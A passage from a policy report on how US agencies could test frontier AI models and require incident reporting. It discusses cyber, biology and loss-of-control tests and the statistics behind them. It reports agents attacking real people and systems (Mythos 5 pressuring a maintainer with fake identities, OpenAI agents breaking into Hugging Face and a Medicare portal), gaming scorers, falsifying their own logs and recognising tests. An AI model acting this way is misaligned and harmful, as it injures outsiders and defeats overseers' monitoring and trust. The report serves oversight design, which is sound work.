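In 2024, CAISI dealt with the companies and ran the unclassified tests, while the NSA did the classified cyber work. That arrangement looks better than having either agency lead alone. The main argument against returning to it is that CAISI may be too weak to insist on an answer from an agency many times its size. More money and a legal right to other agencies' assistance would help.

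### The other candidates

The Energy Department is the best source of nuclear expertise because its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) oversees Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the laboratories that develop and maintain American nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is classified as soon as it is created, so even an expert physicist without the right clearance can't be told whether a model's answer is correct. The NNSA has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test AI models for dangerous nuclear knowledge.

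The laboratories also have chemists, biologists and some of the world's fastest computers. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gave the Energy Department a role in developing the science of evaluation and building secure places to test AI systems. S. 2938 would put the department in charge of testing. The department's independence is less clear than its skill, because it would be testing the systems of AI companies with which it has a supercomputing agreement.

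CISA is better suited to acting on test results than to producing them. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, but it can't make a developer submit a model. Order 14409 gave it 30 days to strengthen the defences of civilian networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It has fewer people to do this work after losing nearly a third of its staff in 2025.

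The export bureau has the strongest legal powers of any candidate but probably the least ability to test. Its staff know licences, shipments and sanctions evasion. Its Under Secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, took part in the first White House discussions of Mythos. Since the June directive, developers have had good reason to worry about what the bureau learns. CAISI is in the same department, so a company might withhold a worrying result from CAISI for fear that the bureau will use it in an is-informed letter. A rule separating the two offices' files would reduce that fear but would slow officials down in an emergency.

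The health agencies are the most neglected. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps license laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has long run experiments on volunteers. Their scientists could choose a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one and judge how well a novice carries it out. But their legal powers cover laboratories, drugs and research grants, not AI models, and Homeland Security and the Pentagon hold much of the government's secret knowledge about biological weapons. A planner could build on the NIH's membership in CAISI's interagency taskforce, which it joined as a founding member in 2024 along with ten Energy Department laboratories.

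The entries on trust and independence in this table are judgments, and a developer might well disagree with them.

| Agency | Legal mandate | Technical staff | Classified knowledge | Developers' trust | Independence | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Commerce directive, no statute | Strong but few | Limited | High | Weaker since its staff began reporting to the White House | About $10 million a year |
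| NSA | Order 14409, for cyber only | Many skilled hackers | Deep on cyber | Mixed | Helps set the test it applies | Large but secret |
| Energy laboratories | Nuclear weapons law | Many scientists | Deep on nuclear | Fairly good | Partners with AI companies | Over $20 billion a year for nuclear security, nearly all for other work |
| CISA | Defence of civilian networks | Reduced | Some, on threats | Moderate | Ordinary political control | Over $2 billion a year, for other work |
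| Export bureau | Export control law | Few model testers | Some, on foreign buyers | Low since June 2026 | Ordinary political control | Mostly for licensing and enforcement |
| Health agencies | Laboratory, drug and research law | Strong in biology | Limited | Little contact | Ordinary political control | Large, for other work |

### The Super Intelligence Force

Reuters reported that Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, is also Director of National Intelligence. Trump announced that the force would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. It doesn't test models. Geller (2026) pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was missing from the project. The omission is strange because CISA is the agency that normally works with critical infrastructure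 operators.

The task force adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October and has 120 days to answer hard questions about how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the 120 days began that day, they end on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the President's outside science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The report could lead officials to clearly assign biology and loss of control to specific agencies, which Order 14409 did not do.

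Clayton would be poorly placed to settle disputes between CAISI and the NSA because, as Director of National Intelligence, he heads the intelligence community, which includes the NSA. Even if he were fair, CAISI's staff and the developers would have reason to doubt it, and a testing programme needs both groups to accept his decisions.

CAISI's chain of command has become unclear. In about April, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the office with him, according to the report that Reuters cited. A White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the later plan to move three of its senior officials. By November, CAISI staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that political officials will soften findings the industry dislikes, while others expect the move to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more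 money.

White House backing could help CAISI get a reply from the NSA, but it could also give officials an early look at results that might embarrass the President or a company he favours. A written rule could keep most of the benefit by letting White House staff set CAISI's priorities and deadlines but not change its findings. The rule would also require CAISI to keep a dated record of any request to change a finding.

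### Dividing the work under each design

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. CAISI finds nothing alarming in the model's hacking ability. On 25 March the NSA reports that the model can break into a kind of industrial controller that CAISI had no authority to test.

Under voluntary agreements, the agencies wouldn't need to settle the disagreement. CAISI would remain the single contact and pass on both results in as much detail as secrecy rules allowed, and the developer would decide what to do. The NSA would run the classified cyber tests, Energy the nuclear ones, and a joint team from CAISI, Energy, Homeland Security and the health agencies the biological ones. The National Cyber Director could coordinate the cyber work and OSTP the science, as long as one of them was clearly responsible for the timetable. If two agencies wanted the model for its last free week, that office would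 choose between them.

Because required evaluation would put developers under a legal duty and a deadline, Congress should make one agency responsible for finishing it. CAISI is the best choice if it gets enough money. It would need a right to get help from the NSA and the Energy Department within a fixed number of days. Lawyers elsewhere in the Commerce Department, or at the Justice Department, should pursue developers that refuse evaluation, so that the testers don't have to threaten people whose cooperation they need. A separate office could license private auditors.

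In the example, CAISI would publish its own result and state that another agency had reached a different one, without giving details of the controller. OMB would need to make sure that the budgets of the NSA, Energy and the health agencies included money for the tests. Otherwise each agency would treat the tests as a favour to Commerce and do them last.

Under a release condition, someone has to decide whether a model can be released. That person shouldn't be the NSA's director, who would be ruling on the NSA's own test, or CAISI's director, who depends on the developers' goodwill. The Commerce Secretary is a plausible choice, despite the department's duty to promote business, because the Senate confirms the Secretary and Congress can demand an explanation. The statute should say whose finding counts for each danger. If the NSA led on cyber, its finding about the controller would stand unless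 an outside assessor, such as one of Liu's research centres, found a technical error. The Secretary would then have until 31 March to decide whether the finding justified holding back the model. The export bureau would be involved only if the developer tried to send a restricted model abroad.

Agencies that objected to the Secretary's plan could take it to the National Security Council staff, who already have procedures for bringing cabinet departments together. The staff would need a short deadline, perhaps five days, and would have to involve the economic and science offices so that the defence and intelligence agencies didn't decide alone. If the agencies still disagreed, the Secretary would make and sign the decision. A company challenging it in court would then know which official had made it and which finding it relied on. Neither was clear when the government held back GPT-5.6.

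## Whether the tests are good enough to carry a legal duty

A Commerce Secretary who held back a model because of a test would have to defend that test in court. The company's lawyers would ask why the testers chose those tasks, how many times they ran them and whether another laboratory would have got the same result. Testers could answer these questions well for some hacking tests, but they would struggle more with tests for biology and loss of control, where two competent teams can test the same model and report very different numbers.

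### How testers build a test

Testers start with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they already have and what they would need from the AI. A gang that can't write its own exploits needs much more help to break into a hospital's network than a foreign intelligence service does, so the two threats require different tests.

The testers then choose tasks that stand in for the threat. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses two kinds for hacking. Narrow tasks measure single skills at four levels of difficulty. Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. Ranges are closer to the real threat, but each run takes longer.

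The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities. Testers switch off the safeguards, supply tools, allow plenty of time and try different instructions. If they do this badly, the model looks weaker than it is, and nobody can prove that they found everything the model can do. A developer that wants a low score has a reason not to try hard, which is a good argument for letting government engineers do this work.

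A test of uplift also needs a comparison group, such as novices with only a search engine. Hacking tests more often use an older model, or the time a human expert would take, as the comparison.

Finally, somebody has to set the threshold, the test result that triggers consequences for the developer. Measurement can't determine that threshold, because it depends on how much risk the public should accept. Khan, in a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, adds that even cyber and weapons tests lack agreed methods, so two laboratories could make different but defensible choices at every stage.

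### Computing power or measured capability

The FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 pick out models by the computing used to train them, while Order 14409 relies on measured hacking skill. A computing threshold is much easier to apply because, before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how many operations it will take and needs no test to find out whether the law covers it.

But computing power is only an indirect measure of danger. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after three years a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computing, and would fall outside both bills. The figure also excludes anything the developer adds after training, such as better tools.

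Capability tests measure the danger directly, but they can only be run once the model exists, and their results depend on how well the testers elicit its capabilities. If the threshold is secret, as it is under Order 14409, the developer can't check its own model against it in advance.

A law could sensibly use computing power to determine who must submit a model and measured capability to determine what happens next. Officials would also need a way to make developers submit a smaller model if it did surprisingly well on a cheap screening test.

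### Sixty failures

If a model fails an attack in all 60 test attempts, starting afresh each time, its true success rate could still be about 5%.

The shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three. When every attempt fails, the highest plausible success rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of attempts. Here that is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. The rule works because a model with success rate *p* fails all 60 attempts with probability (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%.

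Software that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts will probably succeed eventually if it can keep trying. The table assumes that a model passes the test if it has no successes in 60 attempts, and that an attacker can make 100 attempts.

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that the model passes the test | Chance that the attacker succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 10% |
| 1% | 55% | 63% |
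| 3% | 16% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 99% |

With this pass mark, the test can fail an acceptable model or pass a dangerous one. If Congress thought a 1% success rate acceptable, a model at that rate would still fail 45% of the time. About one in six models with a 3% rate would pass, even though that rate would almost certainly give this attacker a success.

To be 95% confident that a model's true success rate is below 1%, testers need to see it fail about 300 times in a row, or about 3,000 times for 0.1%. Running that many attempts is easy with written questions, expensive on a cyber range and infeasible with human volunteers.

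Retests make the test easier to pass. A developer whose model has a 3% rate would have a 41% chance of passing at least once if it took the 60-attempt test three times. A statute would have to require testers to count every attempt, including those from earlier tests.

The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers properly drew out the model's abilities. If all 60 runs used the same broken tool, the testers learned little more than they would have from one run.

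A success is far easier to interpret than a failure. If a model breaks into a network once in 60 attempts, the testers know that it can. Present tests are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, which matters for almost every legal duty that Congress might attach to them.

### Cyber tests keep running out of difficulty

The best-known cyber range results come from ten attempts each. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in three of its ten attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that it averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level narrow tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

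ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that, a month after the launch, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model completed the range in six of ten attempts. The earlier version had completed it in three of ten, so the success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and about 26% to 88% for six. The better evidence of progress is that the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no model had completed before.

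UK AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, though GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

A regulation that made The Last Ones its threshold in April would have looked demanding then, but by December it would have been useless for telling a strong model from a much stronger one. The statute should therefore let testers choose the tasks and replace a range as soon as models start to finish it reliably.

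CAISI's published work shows that officials can rank models fairly well. CAISI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. Two of the benchmarks used questions that the developer couldn't have trained on. CAISI was suitably careful in its cyber assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, judging that it "probably" had the strongest hacking skills of any open-weight model at its release but was well behind the best closed American ones. In July, CAISI called its results for Kimi K3, also Chinese, preliminary because they came from a small set of benchmarks.

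Rankings can help officials decide how thoroughly to test each model. If a quick test shows that a new hosted model is clearly weaker at hacking than several already on sale, they could test it lightly and spend their time on the strongest models. They should be more cautious with open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best public test of biological uplift, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took eight weeks. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and set them five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety filters. The staff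 who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%). The comparison group matters because, without it, a newspaper could have reported that AI had helped four amateurs through the main steps of making a virus.

But the trial doesn't show that the models were harmless. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and 21 of the 22 intermediate steps were reached by more people in that group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

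The range is wide because very few volunteers completed the core tasks. The researchers had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take more than 600 volunteers, by a standard calculation.

Tests on a computer suggest the opposite. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't making full use of the models' abilities.

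Both results can be true, because a model may be able to give the right answer while its user lacks the practical skill to carry it out or the knowledge to ask for it. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People may get better at using these systems, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

A regulator can't repeat this trial for every model. The laboratory work alone would take longer than the 30-day window in Order 14409, and the results came out almost six months after that work ended, when developers had already released newer models. The government could fund a large trial every year or so and use it to check whether quick written tests predict anything about how people perform in the laboratory. At present, a high score on a written test is a reason to be careful with a model, but officials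 can't use it to work out how many more people could make a weapon.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real maintainer

The most worrying evidence about loss of control came from a July 2026 test in which UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, not studying loss of control. The test used seven models and 122 runs. UK AISI had turned off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents went outside the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of the ten, out of 43 runs with that model.

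In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then replayed the episode with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet. Mythos 5 had described its target as part of the simulation, so the researchers edited its notes on its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. When asked directly after about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it carry on with the task, it attacked in every run, even with 16 edits.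 When they also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would therefore have scored well on a written test of whether it understood the rules. The testers could learn how it behaved only by giving it a long, difficult job and watching. Any legal duty to test for loss of control should require watching the model do this kind of work, because questionnaires are cheap and developers will be tempted to rely on them.

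The same researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
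| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The zeros mean different things, and a pass mark of 5%, which would approve the bottom four models, would ignore the difference. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same habits might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is better, unless it behaved well because it had noticed the test.

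Two laboratories can also get very different results for the same model. Anthropic's own simulations found severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs with Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The British figure for that model was 0.3%. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different things, so both could be right. But if the limit were 5%, Mythos 5.1 would pass the British test and fail Anthropic's, and a company would prefer the test its model passes.

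### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so its results may reveal little about how it behaves in ordinary use. In the British scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend, in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests more often.

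Recognizing a test can also push the result the other way. A model that concludes the network and the people on it are fake may attack them because nobody would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, which was true of every run. But it sometimes pointed to flaws in the simulation that weren't there, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). It is still unclear how this affected its behaviour, so its 32% could be too high or too low.

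The problem also occurs outside British tests. In about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behaviour tests, Mythos Preview considered that it might be under test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that this happened most in situations such as resisting a shutdown, where testers most need a reliable result.

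More realistic simulations will help for a while. Testers should also publish how often each model suspected a test, next to its score, so that nobody treats good behaviour as strong evidence when the model suspected it was being tested. Bad behaviour deserves more weight, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. Mythos 5, for example, described a real maintainer as simulated and attacked him or her.

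### The break-in at Hugging Face

A law that requires dangerous-capability tests also requires somebody to run very capable hacking agents with their safeguards off. In July 2026 OpenAI ran such a test and lost control of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators, including one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

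On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. On 11 July the effort grew into an attack by about 700 agents on Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

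In some of their reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found successful falsifications, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. This may be the most awkward finding for a regulator, because if an agent can alter the record of a test, neither its score nor its apparent good behaviour is reliable evidence. The records therefore have to be stored where the agent can't reach them.

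METR's account has limits, though they don't cast much doubt on the main events. Its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact material it had not made public. METR also acknowledges that it made some decisions about the report partly because it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

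Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar failures from the same year, in which its models got into real systems because an outside partner had accidentally connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. One happened in January, and Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but one common failure: "You just don't test without monitoring."

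UK AISI has drawn much the same lesson. Its security team caught the July incident through general monitoring, three days after the behaviour began. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and checks that the model can solve each task in the intended way. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) is right that the model's surroundings must prevent harm however the model behaves.

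Congress should apply that standard to government testers and private auditors as well as developers. It would slow some tests and make a few less realistic, because real attackers have internet access. But testers who skip it risk losing access to models. eWeek reports that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations after the British incident and kept Mythos 5.1 out of UK AISI's testing before release. A legal duty would prevent such withdrawals, but forcing a developer to hand a model to a careless laboratory would be hard to defend.

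### What a test before release misses

Even a perfect test covers only one version of a model at one point in time. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished a range that the launch version had not. Developers also add tools, longer memory and ways for agents to work in teams. A full retest after every small change would be impractical, but testers could run a short, fixed set of tasks after each update and repeat the full test if the score changed by more than chance would explain.

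A test just before release also comes late. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was an internal OpenAI system, and all the damage happened inside a developer's own testing programme. After its own incident, UK AISI warned that harm may now come from agents in internal research settings as well as from members of the public who misuse a released model. Tests for loss of control are more useful before a developer lets a model work unattended on the developer's network, which may be months before public release.

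When a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove the safeguards, so a test score with the safeguards on is almost irrelevant. Users can also train the model further and attach tools that didn't exist at the time of testing. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards, give the model the best tools available and allow a margin for later improvement.

### Which duties the tests can bear

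The Institute for Security and Technology wants staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation to become more central than tests before launch. That is sensible, but the tests can already support several legal duties, as long as the law doesn't treat a good result as proof of safety.

| Duty | Cyber | Biology | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the model for testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, before wide internal use |
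| Report the method, number of attempts and results | Yes | Yes, without dangerous details | Yes, with how often the model suspected a test |
| Delay release for a fixed period after a bad result | Yes, if testers can repeat the attack | Yes, as a precaution, with outside review | Yes, if the model acted and didn't merely describe acting |
| Treat a good result as proof of safety | No | No | No |

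The third duty is the hardest to justify for biology. A high score on a written test may greatly overstate what a novice could do with the model, so a delay would sometimes hold back a harmless one. A delay of a few weeks still seems reasonable, because little could be done about an epidemic once it began, but a year's delay on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

The last row is a problem for Senator Cantwell's framework, which would require an auditor to confirm that a model met safety standards before release. An auditor could honestly confirm that the developer had run 300 attempts, kept the test sealed and fixed what it found, but nobody could certify that the model would not help with an attack or escape its operators. If Congress wants a rule that models must pass before release, it should base the standard on the testing and fixes that an auditor can confirm.

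That leaves open weights, where a mistake is permanent and a pass is most valuable. The government could get better evidence by requiring the developer to offer such a model as a hosted service, with monitoring, for a few months before publishing the weights. Thousands of customers would try far more than 60 things, many of which would not look like a test. The developer could still switch the model off during this period.

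## Who must tell whom what, and how secrets are protected

When a frontier model misbehaves, its developer is usually the first to find out and sometimes the only one. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand records, but federal law otherwise requires almost none of the warnings that should follow such a discovery. Most information gets shared because a company or an official chooses to share it.

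| From and to | What they share, and when | Duty today | What deters sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | Models, up to 30 days before partners get them; reports after incidents; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Voluntary at federal level; state law requires the reports and summaries in California now and in New York from January | Lawsuits, leaks and export controls |
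| Government to developer | Test findings, once testers have them | None; Order 14409 leaves it to officials | Secrecy rules |
| Agency to agency | Test results and incident reports, as they arrive | Mostly discretion | Rivalry, and worry about how the other agency will use them |
| Developer to developer | Ways around safeguards and failures of containment, on discovery | None | Competition and antitrust law |
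| United States to allied governments | Models, test findings and warnings | None | A wish to fix American systems first |

### An agent in a Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards typical of public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it turned to a public website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, and found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from documents that the Australian government released in November.

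The agent read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had written files to the server, and that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had already mentioned the test file in its first email to the government. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

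By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident while searching "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began that search after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon and confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real. The Prime Minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

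The press reported 84 days between the breach and the email giving notice of it, but that count used the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. With both dates in the same time zone, the gap was 83 days.

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before briefing the agencies in full, but conceded that it should have passed on its early findings. Albanese said it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government server that the people responsible for the server did not know about. The delay is hard to defend, because a two-line warning would have let them take the site offline while OpenAI finished its investigation.

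The Australian side then lost five more days, partly because the email had gone to an inbox that staff checked once a day. A reporting duty is much less useful if nobody has named the person who should get the report.

### Three clocks

California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, says the 15 days run from discovery. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident presents an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

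New York's RAISE Act has a similar 24-hour rule but allows 72 hours for all other incidents. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the clock when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Without the second trigger, a company could postpone its deadline by putting off that determination.

The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Only the victim has to report, so a developer would not have to report an incident that its own AI agent caused at another organization.

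CIRCIA's reporting duty also hasn't begun, because it needs a rule that CISA hasn't finished. In July, after CISA had missed its statutory deadline, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reported that the rule was expected within about two months. CISA sent it to the White House on 1 October, according to Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reported that it was still there on 10 November. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quoted National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

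The table applies each reporting deadline to the Medicare breach. It uses 12 August as the date of discovery, although OpenAI may have noticed the breach a little earlier.

| Law | When the clock would start | Deadline | Who would get the report | Does the breach count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 12 August | 27 August | California's Office of Emergency Services | Probably not |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | 12 August | 15 August | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Probably not |
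| CIRCIA, had its rule been in force and the victim been a covered American operator | 15 September, when the victim confirmed the flaw | 18 September | CISA | Depends on the final definition |

California's and New York's laws probably would not have required a report at all, as the last column shows. If they had, OpenAI's email of 10 September would have missed California's deadline by 14 days and New York's by 26.

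An encyclopedia entry on the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists four kinds of critical safety incident under the New York law. Three involve actual harm: a theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that materializes, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that this deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. California uses nearly the same definition. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach in Australia, and the published accounts describe an agent hacking a stranger's server but don't describe it deceiving OpenAI.

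The Hugging Face break-in is harder to classify. Some of the agents falsified records of their own actions, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not their honesty. A regulator could argue that the fourth definition fits, and OpenAI could answer that the falsifications were small.

A federal definition should include any case where a model gets into a real computer system without the owner's permission, even if no one is hurt. This would produce more reports, some of them trivial, but it would also catch near misses, which are the least harmful way to learn how agents escape. Congress should write this definition into the statute. Khan points out that four years after CIRCIA passed, nobody has settled what counts as a reportable incident, and she fears the same for "critical safety incident".

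### Finding the incident in the first place

All three deadlines start only when somebody notices the incident. In the Medicare case, cutting the limit from 15 days to 72 hours would have saved 12 days, whereas prompt detection would have saved about 54. A law that only shortened the deadline could even give developers a reason not to look for incidents. Congress should therefore also require developers to monitor what their agents send to outside systems and to keep those records for about a year. This is a realistic requirement, since UK AISI caught its own July incident in three days through general monitoring.

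There is a reasonable case for a longer deadline. Early reports are often wrong, and an agency that receives many poorly understood reports may miss the serious one. New York partly addresses this by letting developers amend their reports. A federal law could require a few lines within 72 hours, stating what the model accessed and whether the security gap is still open, and allow another month for a full explanation.

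None of the three laws requires anyone to tell the victim. If California had received a report about the Medicare portal, it could have shared the report with another government but would not have had to. The federal duty should require the developer to warn the owner of the affected system at the same time as it reports to CISA.

Even without an incident, large developers must send both states confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks the developers have assessed from using their models internally. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* describes California's version. These summaries are relevant to the Medicare breach because the agent was an internal one. But a quarterly summary of catastrophic risk could easily leave out a model that breaks into websites to finish its research.

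New York law gives the President an unusually easy way to start a federal reporting channel. The state's regulator can recognise a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to New York's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard and send copies of its reports to New York, and breaking that standard would violate New York law. CISA could write such guidance without Congress. It would bind only those that opted in, but developers would have a good reason to do so if it meant filling in one form instead of two.

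### The clearinghouse in section 2(d)

A model that finds thousands of software flaws creates a different sharing problem. Ten companies using the same model may each report the same flaws to the software's maintainers, who may be volunteers.

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to form a clearinghouse for these flaws. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and announced that it was already taking in and prioritising flaws. The clearinghouse is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

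*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Gold Eagle is meant to collect reports of flaws that AI has found, check that they are real and merge duplicates. It discloses the flaws through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses to coordinate with software makers, then helps operators decide which patches to install first. It is also supposed to stop organisations from scanning the same software for the same problems.

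Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the initiative can't order a company to fix anything. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) expects an early focus on banks. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), the administration had not said at launch who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. The article also expected Anthropic to take part.

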